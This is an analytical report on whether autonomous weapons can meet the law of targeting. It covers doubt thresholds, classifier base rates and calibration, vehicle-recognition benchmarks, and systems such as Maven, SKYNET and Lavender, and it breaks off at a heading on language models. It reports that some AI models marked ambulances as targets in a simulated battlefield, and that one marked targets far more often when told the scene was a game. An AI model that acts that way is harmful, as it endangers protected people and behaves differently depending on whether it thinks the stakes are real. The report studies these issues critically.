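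Wood has since abandoned the idea. An endnote in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* calls the commentary's position arguably incorrect, because no enemy is truly defenceless unless captured or incapacitated. An unarmed person can still kill, and even a hopelessly outgunned soldier can choose to go on fighting. This view fits better with how armies behave, since pilots regularly bomb troops who cannot shoot back. It also simplifies the weapon's task, because it no longer has to compare its armour with the enemy's rifles. In Wood's later account, context affects what the attacker can be expected to know, but not whether the enemy is protected.

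### What the law reserves to people

The ICRC argues that machines may carry out technical tasks, but that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for that decision. It cites the wording of Article 57, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a 2019 report in which a group of government experts called human judgment essential for using such weapons lawfully. The argument applies even to a machine that classifies people perfectly, so test results can neither support nor refute it.

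Heller, Wood and the ICRC agree that the machine decides nothing. In their view, it applies criteria that people have chosen, so people have already made the decision. They disagree about how closely that decision must fit the particular target. Wood thinks the commander needs a reasonable and defensible expectation of what the weapon will do. The ICRC requires the commander to be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, which is much harder when the targets are people.

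Article 57 makes people responsible for verifying targets but does not say whether they must assess each one individually. It also requires constant care to spare civilians, and this duty is the basis of the strongest legal argument for using autonomous weapons. Heller argues that the duty would oblige a state to use an autonomous weapon if the weapon would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would.

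## How sure must an attacker be, and can that be a number?

An attacker who has done everything feasible to verify a target may still be unsure whether it is lawful. The law has a rule for such cases, but it does not specify how much doubt is too much. Soldiers can work with that vagueness, but an autonomous weapon requires a more definite standard. It attacks whenever a match is close enough, so its design or settings must determine how close is enough.

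### The rule on doubt

Additional Protocol I presumes civilian status in case of doubt, both for people (Article 50(1)) and for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools (Article 52(3)).

The governments that negotiated the protocol left open how much doubt triggers the rule. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes two proposals to make the rule on persons more precise, neither of which the conference adopted. Australia wanted the presumption to last until someone's status was "otherwise established". Belgium and Britain wanted it to last until there were reasonable grounds to think that the person was about to commit a hostile act.

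Sari compares the different ways states have since read the rule. The strictest reading comes from the ICRC's 1987 commentary, under which even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information. Many lawyers reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. Britain gives people the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. Under its manual, being a man of military age is not enough to make someone a target. Only Norway's standard translates directly into a number, a probability above 50%.

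Until 2023 the US Department of Defense denied that the presumption of civilian status was part of customary law. *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, published by Articles of War, quotes the department's lawyers arguing that a presumption would demand more certainty than the realities of war allow. Members of Congress and several legal scholars objected. On 31 July 2023 the department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, announced a revised manual in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets. Commanders may still attack despite some doubt, as long as they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and try to limit civilian harm.

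The revision changed the commander's starting presumption, but not how much evidence the commander needs. Brian Cox objected in Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* that lawyers would now have to advise commanders to presume that a target is a civilian without being able to tell them what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. Sari was still citing the 2023 text in 2026. But people must also apply the manual, and Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that the department has removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm.

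American forces have also used standards that sound more exact. In Afghanistan and Iraq, positive identification meant "reasonable certainty" that a proposed target was legitimate. A 2013 policy on counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty", both that the target was the right one and that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants. Neither standard specified a percentage. Schmitt and Schauss regard such standards as policy, which can be stricter than the law.

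### Deriving a threshold

Decision theory can turn "sure enough" into a number if someone is willing to compare two mistakes. Suppose an attacker must either fire now or let the person go. Letting a fighter go has a cost, B, because he may kill someone later. Killing a civilian has a cost, C. If p is the probability that the person is a fighter, then:

- holding fire has an expected cost of p × B
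- firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C

Firing is the better choice only if (1 − p) × C is less than p × B, where p is the probability that the target is a fighter, C is how bad it is to kill a civilian, and B is how bad it is to spare a fighter. This rearranges to p > C / (B + C). If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter, the threshold is 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5, which is the Norwegian standard. If killing a civilian is 99 times as bad, it is 0.99.

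The law already refers to these consequences in words. According to the revised American manual, what is reasonable may depend on the risk to civilians from a wrong decision, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage expected. Schmitt and Schauss propose multiplying the value of an attack's desired effect by the probability of achieving it, and comparing the result with the value of the unintended harm multiplied by its probability. Their formula reduces to the threshold above if the attack is equally likely to kill the person whether he is a fighter or a civilian, and if killing a fighter would certainly have the desired effect. They offer it only as a way of thinking, and warn that nobody can put exact values on its terms.

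Balancing harms like this can produce the awkward result that the formula recommends attacking someone who is probably a civilian. If failing to attack a rebel commander would be nine times as bad as killing a civilian, for example, the threshold drops to 0.1. Schmitt and Schauss accept that a very valuable target can justify an attack despite a significant likelihood of misidentification, but they give no figure.

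Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, criticises this balancing and argues for a minimum. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise the proposal, an attacker must at least reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, however valuable the target. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on what the person is about to do. A reasonable belief is enough if three armed men seem about to attack a much larger group. The attacker must be more confident if the men threaten only about three people, and more confident still if they pose no immediate threat. Haque argues that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone else from doing so, which in effect makes C larger. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that the minimum should be a preponderance of the evidence, and that this minimum already reflects the distinction between killing and letting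 die, so applying the distinction again above it counts it twice.

The case for some minimum is strong. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled out attacks on a person when it is not reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant (quoted in Michael Schmitt, *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack*, Articles of War, 2023). Someone who thinks a man is probably a civilian cannot, it seems, reasonably believe that he is a combatant. On that reading, p must be above one half whatever the formula gives.

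The formula also leaves out everyone except the possible target. Even if an attacker is certain that a man is a fighter, the expected harm to the family beside him could still be excessive under the separate test of proportionality.

The formula also omits the option to wait and look again. Suppose C is nine times B and the attacker is 95% sure that a man is a fighter. Under the formula, the attacker should fire, at an expected loss of 0.05 × 9, or 0.45 times B. But if one more minute of watching would settle who the man is, and a fighter would have a 20% chance of escaping in that time, the expected loss from waiting is 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.19 times B. Waiting is then better, even though p is above the threshold. The legal duty to verify targets also supports waiting. An attacker can therefore rely on a threshold only once further checking is no longer feasible.

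### Why a good classifier can be mostly wrong

The threshold applies to the probability that a particular person is a fighter, given everything the attacker knows. Developers usually report instead how often a classifier recognises fighters and how often it wrongly flags civilians. These figures can look excellent even when most of the people it flags are civilians.

If 20 of the 1,000 adults in a valley are fighters, a classifier that flags 95% of fighters and 5% of civilians will flag 19 fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians. Only 28% of the 68 people it flags are fighters. A weapon that attacked everyone flagged would hit more than twice as many civilians as fighters.

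This happens because civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1, while the classifier is only 19 times as likely to flag a fighter as to flag a civilian. The share of fighters among everyone the weapon observes is the base rate, and the same classifier performs very differently as it changes:

| Fighters per 1,000 adults | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
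|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 320 | 304 | 34 | 90% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

To meet a threshold of 0.9, this classifier would have to be used where almost a third of the adults are fighters, which might be true of a trench line but not of a market town. Recognising fighters better would hardly help in the valley, because even if the classifier flagged all 20, the share of flagged people who are fighters would rise only to 29%. To reach 0.9 there, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%, or roughly two civilians out of 980. Confirming a rate that low would also take trials with a great many civilians.

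A second look needs to bring in different information, such as another sensor, a closer view or someone who knows the person flagged. If the same classifier examined the 68 people again and made its errors independently, it would flag 18 of the 19 fighters but only two or three of the 49 civilians, and about 88% of those flagged twice would be fighters. But errors are rarely independent. If the software mistook a shepherd's staff for a rifle the first time, it will probably do so again a minute later.

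The same arithmetic applies to vehicles. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a loitering weapon that identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. The share of its targets that are buses depends on how many buses it encounters, which Trumbull does not specify. If it encountered ten armoured vehicles and ten buses, about nine in ten of its targets would be armoured vehicles. With ten armoured vehicles and 100 buses, about half would be buses.

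Trumbull suggests launching the weapon at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools. In the formula, launching at night lowers C, because a bus hit at night is very unlikely to have children in it. Avoiding schools, where the buses park, changes the base rate, but neither precaution makes the weapon better at recognising a bus.

### What a confidence score means

A confidence score of 0.95 means a 95% probability, and can be compared directly with the threshold, only if the system is calibrated. A calibrated system's scores match how often it is right, so about 95% of the people to whom it gives a score of 0.95 for "fighter" are fighters. Engineers check this by grouping test cases by score and counting how many in each group the system got right. If it got only 80% of the cases that scored 0.95 right, they can rescale the scores.

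A perfectly calibrated system can still be useless for finding fighters. Since 2% of the adults in the valley are fighters, a system that gave every adult a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish the fighters from everyone else.

A system calibrated in testing can also lose its calibration when it is used somewhere else. Suppose engineers tested the valley classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and 95% of the people it flagged were fighters. They would correctly give each flag a score of 0.95. In the valley, where fighters are rarer, a person with that score has only a 28% chance of being a fighter. A 90% chance there would require a score of about 0.998 on the scale calibrated in the test. An engineer who knew what share of the valley's people were fighters could correct for this, but an army rarely knows that share, which also changes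 when a rebel unit arrives or families flee.

Even a score that is calibrated for the right place may measure something other than what the law requires, such as whether a man is armed instead of whether he is a fighter. A score may also be right for 95% of people overall but wrong for most of those who carry long tools, whereas the law requires a judgment about the particular person under attack. That judgment should draw on all the information reasonably available to the attacker. If a village elder has told the army that a wedding party will be on the road, and nobody has entered this into the weapon's data, the score will not reflect it.

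### The objection to numbers

The ICRC also objects to formulae when there is doubt about whether a person is a legitimate target, saying such cases cannot be reduced to numerical values. People more sympathetic to the military's needs also reject a fixed number. Sari calls the search for one misconceived, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Schmitt thinks responsible attackers weigh these things case by case, mostly by intuition.

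An automated trigger has a threshold of certainty whether or not anyone states it. In Sari's own account of the Harpy and the SPICE-250, a person decides before launch how certain a match must be. A general model that answers only "attack" or "hold fire" may show no score, but its training and instructions still determine how many civilians it will wrongly attack for each fighter it finds. Testers can estimate that ratio even if the developers never chose it.

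The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the value judgment behind a threshold. If a weapon attacks at a calibrated probability of 0.8, whoever set that threshold has treated killing a civilian as four times as bad as sparing a fighter. At 0.99, the ratio is 99 to 1. A government might be reluctant to publish such a ratio, but an unpublished ratio is still built into the weapon, and is harder for a lawyer or a commander to challenge.

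The reply answers only part of the objection, because it shows that the weapon has a threshold but not that the threshold is lawful in every situation the weapon will meet. A commander could set a higher threshold for a town than for a trench line, and software could raise or lower it during the mission according to written rules. But some of the facts that should change the threshold, such as whether friendly troops are in danger or whether there is time for another look, may emerge only after launch. A soldier who learns that a patrol is no longer under threat can demand more certainty before firing, but the weapon can do so only if it receives that information and someone has planned for it.

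## How well do machines recognise military vehicles and equipment?

Tanks, artillery and missile launchers should be the easiest targets for a machine. They are military by nature, few civilian objects look like them, and engineers have spent decades training software to recognise them. Whether an army may attack such an object depends on whether anything is there, what type of object it is, whose it is, and whether it is still in military use. Nearly all published tests measure only how well software answers the first two questions.

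### The MSTAR benchmark

The best-known test uses synthetic aperture radar, which combines the echoes that an aircraft collects along its flight path into an image of the ground, by day or night and in any weather. In the late 1990s the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published a collection of these images called MSTAR. The standard test covers ten types of vehicle: two tanks (the T-62 and T-72), four lighter armoured vehicles, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Engineers train software on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal, then test it on 3,203 taken at 15°.

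Modern software gets about 99% of the test images right, but these are very similar to the training images because the radar's angle differs by only 2°. Researchers therefore also test at steeper angles. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, averaged the results of methods trained on three types of vehicle at 17° and found that the methods were right 98.15% of the time at 30° but only 76.32% at 45°. A radar image of a vehicle consists largely of bright points where its surfaces reflect the beam strongly. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a fairly small change of angle can alter which points dominate, and that camouflage or changes to the vehicle's configuration also affect the reflections.

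MSTAR includes three variants each of the T-72 tank and the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), the variants differ slightly in equipment such as side skirts. Recognition methods have handled variants better than steep angles. The method in *Semi-Supervised SAR ATR Framework with Transductive Auxiliary Segmentation* (2023) stayed above 90% accuracy on the variant test, though the vehicles in that test differ from each other much less than a new tank differs from one under camouflage nets.

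### Recognising the ground around the tank

A high score on MSTAR does not prove that software has learned what the vehicles look like. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern image-recognition network that got 99.1% of the test images right. Shaya then repeated the training and the test with the middle of every image, including the vehicle, blanked out, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground must differ consistently between vehicle types, but the details of how the images were collected, which might explain this, are not public.

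Researchers warned of this problem as early as 2004. A network that saw only the vehicle and the ground right next to it still scored 98.5%, which suggests that the vehicles can be recognised without the rest of the background. But the ordinary MSTAR score cannot show which information the software relied on.

To provide a harder test, China's National University of Defense Technology built a dataset called ATRNet-STAR, which *SAR-GTR* (2025) describes as ten times larger than MSTAR. It contains radar images, taken from a drone, of 40 types of civilian car, van, bus, truck and special vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. In one official test, engineers train software on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and test it on a factory area, a town and woodland. Shaya ran this test on the whole image, on the vehicle alone and on the background alone:

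| Input to the network | Accuracy on other images from the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Guessing would score 2.5%. The background improved the network's accuracy in familiar scenes but reduced it in new ones, where removing the background raised accuracy by eight points. Even then, the network identified fewer than a third of the vehicles correctly, so the background explains only part of the drop. The "vehicle only" images still included a little ground around each vehicle, which may explain some of the rest.

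More radar data did not solve the problem. Shaya also tested a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background more than the other network did, and scored 16.8% on new scenes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports finding no good method for handling changes of scene and angle.

In one respect, these figures overstate the difficulty for a weapon. Many of the 40 types are similar cars and trucks, and confusing two models of van would rarely matter to an attacker. A weapon might only need to tell tanks from everything else, which is easier, and the overall score does not measure how well it would do this. The results are better evidence that a score from familiar surroundings is a poor predictor of performance in unfamiliar ones.

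Changes in viewing angle also reduced accuracy. Shaya trained networks on images from some angles and tested them at others, always using the same amount of training data. When the nearest training angle was 15° away, average accuracy was 57%. It fell to 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, though adding images might.

An army cannot photograph every enemy vehicle from every angle, so its library of reference images will also have gaps. Shaya simulated this by giving the network images of 30 vehicle types from two angles, but images of the other ten types from only one. When the two angles were 45° apart, the network recognised those ten types in just 9% of images taken from the angle it had not seen them from. It mislabelled 89.5% of those images as a type it had seen from that angle. Shaya calls these errors "confident", but the experiment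 counted only the names the network gave, not its confidence scores, and the network could not answer "unknown".

Shaya suggests having software check whether the library covers the radar's angle, which is always known, and pass the image to an analyst if it does not. An autonomous weapon has no analyst, so it would have to hold fire.

### From the test range to Ukraine

Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a similar failure, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021). He said an experimental program performed well in ideal conditions, when it searched for one surface-to-surface missile using data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. When engineers switched to a sensor that viewed the ground from almost directly above, and the program had to look for several missiles, it was right "maybe about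 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was about 90%.

Simpson blamed the training data. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, his account does not show which change reduced accuracy the most. He also gave only round figures from one test of an experimental program, so they are weak evidence of how accurate military systems are today.

The public record on the American programme Project Maven is longer but inconsistent. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a claim that the software was about 80% accurate a week into its first combat trials. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's history of Maven, says that more than half of the software's early detections were wrong. The figures could both be right if they measure different things. For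 example, if software finds 80 of 100 vehicles but also flags 100 other objects, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but about 56% of its flags are wrong.

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said the early software was "picking up everything". It assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using it. After some adjustments, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen.

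In 2024, Bloomberg published a comparison of soldiers and the Maven software. As the Kyiv Independent reported it, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. The newspaper gave no figure for soldiers in snow, so its report does not show whether snow affects Maven more than it affects soldiers.

In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that when Russia invaded in February 2022, Maven's algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. American staff gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. By May they were frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, and Kraus reports a record of 267 in one day. The software had evidently become more useful, but people reviewed the targets before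 passing them on, and the count does not show how many were correct.

Ukraine's Defence Ministry said in 2025 that the country's own system, Avengers, could identify about 70% of enemy equipment in video streams and detect an object in 2.2 seconds, according to *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*, an October 2026 article from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. That is fast enough to be very useful to analysts, who cannot watch all of the more than 50,000 video streams that Ukrainian drones produce each month. The figures do not include how often Avengers labels something else as enemy equipment, which matters for a weapon that fires by itself.

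Such systems should improve as training data becomes easier to get. In 2021 Defense One pointed out that pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from many angles were hard to obtain. Ukraine has since opened a secure facility where developers can train models on realistic battlefield data, and *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of video to train AI for drones. Data from Ukraine helps most with recognising Russian equipment seen from drones there, and much less with Chinese equipment that has never appeared there.

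Running the software on the weapon itself adds problems. Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the drones the United States is developing for a possible war with China. Engineers adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese destroyers and showed that they worked some of the time. But spray on a drone boat's lens could interrupt its tracking of a ship, and fitting the algorithms to drones from different manufacturers was difficult.

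Outsiders cannot tell how well the best military systems perform now. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the programme has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. Secret systems may be much better than the public figures suggest, since they can use better sensors and more data. They may also have weaknesses their users have not discovered. Manson calls for concrete public examples of where an algorithm is and is not reliable, and of when the military decided not to rely on one.

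### What general models add

The leading general AI models are much more capable than early Maven, and they can name many kinds of object without special training. They also do better than people on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than people in every category of questions about real scenes. It correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations such as left and right, compared with 87.2% for people. This is only a rough comparison, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. On simulated scenes, people did better than every standard model.

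These models are less consistent than their best scores suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and counted how often a model got a whole family right on repeated tries. By that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

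Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. This matters for a weapon because its camera would see the same vehicle from slightly different positions many times a minute. If its answer changed from one view to the next, whether it attacked could depend on which view it acted on.

However, 96% to 98% is not an estimate of how often these models recognise ordinary objects, because Kelly and colleagues built each family of questions from one that at least one earlier model had got wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of basic vision, also selects questions to remain difficult for models. The best models may do considerably better on a clear photograph of a tank.

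General models that combine images and language may do worse with military sensors. Researchers have begun to apply them to radar, as in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), but radar images look very different from photographs. In Shaya's early tests, two such models, used without further training, did far worse on MSTAR than networks trained specifically for it. Further training may close this gap fairly easily, because the network that scored 99.1% was also trained on photographs first, then on radar images. A general model's score on photographs is therefore weak evidence of how well or badly it would do on radar or infrared images.

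### Whose tank is it, and is it still in use?

Even perfect recognition of a vehicle's type would not establish which side it belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72. If a weapon searched an area containing 60 enemy T-72s and 40 friendly ones, flawless software would identify all 100 as T-72s, including the 40 friendly ones. An attacker can tell them apart only with other information, such as painted markings, radio identification or reports of where friendly units are. MSTAR does not test whether software can tell the sides apart, because its labels give only the type of vehicle. The Ukrainian figure for Avengers refers to "enemy equipment", but it does not show how much the software helped establish that the equipment was Russian. In many cases, the location of the footage may have been enough to establish that.

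At sea, American planners hope to rely on a ship's location. Manson describes the idea of declaring a section of sea a war zone and giving merchant ships time to leave. An algorithm that could detect a ship without identifying it might then be good enough, provided no friendly vessels were there. The ship's presence in the zone after the warning would be the main evidence of whose it was.

Military use is harder to recognise because it can change while the object stays the same. A burnt-out tank may keep much of its shape, even though attacking it would normally bring no military advantage. An infrared camera could show that its engine is cold, but a working tank that has waited in ambush overnight would also have a cold engine. Attacking a wreck usually just wastes a weapon, though it could also kill people salvaging parts from it or children playing on it.

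With vehicles that civilians also use, the same mistake can be much worse. A D7, the bulldozer in MSTAR, might dig trenches for an army one week and clear rubble from a street the next. A program that scored 100% on MSTAR would label it "D7" both times. Similarly, software with a perfect score on ATRNet-STAR could name 40 types of civilian vehicle, but the names would not show whether soldiers had requisitioned one.

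Even when a picture contains evidence of what people are doing with an object, models can misread it. In an example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), people are standing around a light aircraft in a hangar. Its open access panels indicate that they are crew preparing it, but three leading models each identified them as visitors on all three attempts. A model can therefore recognise an aircraft and still misjudge whether people are preparing it to fly, though this single picture, which the developers chose to illustrate a failure, does not show how common such errors are.

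Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that when Vals AI asked 14 leading models to mark military targets on a simulated battlefield, some marked ambulances. The models may have failed to recognise the ambulances, or recognised them and still classed them as targets. Better recognition would fix only the first error. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the task. GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6% of its answers when the researchers presented the scene as real, and in 92% when they called it a computer game.

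## How well do machines tell fighters from protected people?

Testing software on vehicles is fairly straightforward, because the correct label for a T-72 is the same in every photograph. It is rarely possible to tell from a photograph of a person whether an army may lawfully attack them. Researchers therefore test something easier, such as whether software detects a uniform, a rifle or raised hands, or whether someone's movements or phone calls resemble those of known fighters. A good result helps in telling fighters from protected people only if the cue also matches the person's legal status, and published tests seldom check that.

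### Uniforms and weapons

In a war between regular armies, a uniform is the best visible sign that someone is a lawful target. Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that an autonomous weapon must recognize an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier could in the same situation, and says that machines can already do this. For the second claim, Wood cites a 2016 think-tank report and Winter's 2020 law article. Neither tests a recognition system, and Wood gives no error rate.

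He may well be right about clean, distinctive uniforms at close range. But the task can be much harder, as in the war in Ukraine, where soldiers on both sides often wear similar camouflage and mark themselves with strips of coloured tape. A camera has to pick out the tape at a distance, and anyone can change it in a minute. Wood also notes that medics and chaplains belong to the armed forces but are protected from attack, so software that recognised every uniform perfectly could still flag them as targets.

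Weapon detection has a better experimental record. In *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2018), Olmos, Tabik and Herrera trained a detector meant to alert security staff. It found all 304 pistols in the test images but raised 57 false alarms, so about 84% of its alarms were right. But half of the test images contained a pistol, so the share of correct alarms would be much lower on a street where few people carry one.

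Even a perfect rifle detector would not detect participation in hostilities. It would flag the four men in the pickup whether they were rebels or villagers, and it would miss a lookout with a phone. Wood's proposal to attack only people who aim at friendly troops comes closer to identifying participants, but it requires software that can tell where a rifle is pointing and at whom, and the pistol test measured neither ability.

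### Raised hands

Claims that machines can recognise surrender often trace back to the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin built for South Korea's border with the North. In *The South Korean Sentry*, one of the two articles that Wood cites, Velez-Green (2015) says the gun can give spoken warnings and recognise surrender motions, such as dropping a weapon and raising the hands. He cites no test of this, and does not say how often the gun misses a surrender or from how far away it can recognise one. He does say that the gun can reportedly spot people up to two miles away by day and one mile by night, and fire at up to 800 metres.

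The same article says that current robotic sensors cannot distinguish combatants from non-combatants. Samsung's engineers got around this by programming the gun to treat any human in the demilitarised zone as an enemy. Velez-Green considers that reasonable because the zone is heavily fortified and contains no civilians, and most North Korean refugees leave through China. But a few people do cross the border. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier defected by running across it and collapsed after his own side shot him. A gun programmed to recognise surrender only by raised hands might not have detected that he was out of the fight.

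It is also unclear whether the SGR-A1 has ever been able to fire by itself. Samsung said that a person must authorise each shot. Velez-Green cites several reports that the gun has an autonomous mode, but says he cannot be sure. If Samsung was right, a human operator could judge whether someone was surrendering, even if the gun could not.

Modern software can track a person's arms and legs in video, so it can probably recognise raised hands easily in a clear, close view. That would identify a soldier who surrenders by raising his hands, but not one who is unconscious or too badly hurt to lift his arms.

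### Reactions to a warning

The American research programme URSA tried to judge people by how they behaved over time, especially towards a machine. According to DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*, it aimed to tell "hostile and innocent people" apart in cities before American troops met them. In Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), the programme's manager, Philip Root, compared it to a traffic checkpoint "in the wild". A drone would approach a stranger, give a warning or an instruction such as "turn north", and record the response, perhaps several times. A human would then judge how dangerous the person was.

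Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) gives an example from DARPA. A sensor near an overseas base detects someone crossing a junction towards the base, away from the usual footpaths. A drone delivers a warning by loudspeaker, and the person runs into a building. An attacker might run after such a warning, but so might a civilian. American troops had already faced this problem at checkpoints in Iraq.

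Jones, Bixler and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Decision Support for Collaborative, Interactive Classification*, describe ISOLATE, a system developed with URSA money. It worked in a loop:

1. Fixed cameras and cameras on robots tracked people, and software turned their movements into simple activities such as "run" or "move toward".
2. Drones and ground robots carried out "probes". They said hello, played music, broadcast news, handed out water, asked for identification or ordered people to clear the area.
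3. A statistical module used the reactions to update the evidence that each person was a threat.
4. Another component recommended the next probe. Someone who kept avoiding the robots, for instance, would get a "compliance opportunity".
5. A human commander made the final classification, "threat" or "non-threat".

ISOLATE had one to three hours for each mission, too little to learn anyone's routine, and almost no earlier data from the area. The developers relied instead on advice from people who had done similar work and on assumptions about how dangerous and harmless people would react to each probe. They tested the system for more than three years, in simulation and with role players in urban settings. Role players pretending to be attackers may confirm the developers' assumptions simply because they share them.

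The published figures mostly measure whether the automation was helpful. Commanders rated its usefulness 3.66 out of 7, and its probes covered 65% of the area. Jones and colleagues report accuracy only as a graph of a "completeness score", the percentage of people classified correctly minus the percentage classified incorrectly. In the missions on the graph, commanders who delegated more to the system scored higher. But a score of 60 could mean that 60% of people were classified correctly and none incorrectly, or that 80% were classified correctly and 20% incorrectly. The score also gives equal weight to marking a harmless person as a threat and missing an attacker, although the developers wanted the system to be biased against the first error. Jones and colleagues don't report a separate false positive rate.

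The labels also differ from the legal categories. A fighter asleep at home is not an imminent threat but may be a lawful target. "Threat" is closer to the hostile intent that soldiers look for under self-defence rules. Even for judging hostile intent, ISOLATE's output was meant to inform a commander, not to trigger an attack. Paul Scharre, who advised the programme on ethics, told Defense One in 2019 that machines were not very good at judging whether someone is a combatant.

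### Phone records and other data

Communications data can cover months of someone's life and reveal contacts that a camera would not record. SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program, searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers, according to leaked slides that The Intercept published in 2015. It looked for patterns in travel and calls, and for habits such as swapping SIM cards. When set to find half of the known couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people, and a refined version wrongly flagged 0.008%.

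The records covered about 55 million people, so a false-alarm rate of 0.18% would wrongly flag 99,000 of them, and a rate of 0.008% would wrongly flag 4,400. If there were 1,000 couriers and the refined version found 500, only about one in ten of the people it flagged would be a courier.

Even these rates may be too optimistic. Ars Technica reported in 2016 that the agency had only seven known couriers, and trained the software on six to see whether it would find the seventh. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said this was very few, and that the results would be worthless if the agency had tested the software on the same records it was trained on. One of the people with the highest scores was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved travelling to meet militants. The slides do not show that SKYNET selected anyone for a drone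 strike, and people approved those strikes.

Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly had a much more direct role in attacks. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. It scored people on features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. Officers approved each strike, by some accounts after about 20 seconds.

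According to Abraham's sources, the army accepted an error rate of about 10% after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. This figure is more useful than SKYNET's because it describes the people the system flagged. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have had no such affiliation. But a person affiliated with Hamas may have no combat function. One source objected that the training data had included civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted such workers as correct matches. Some of the reported errors came from the data, for example when a militant had given his phone to someone else.

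The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The army's and the officers' accounts conflict on the main point, whether the software's score in effect decided who counted as a militant.

### Asking a language model

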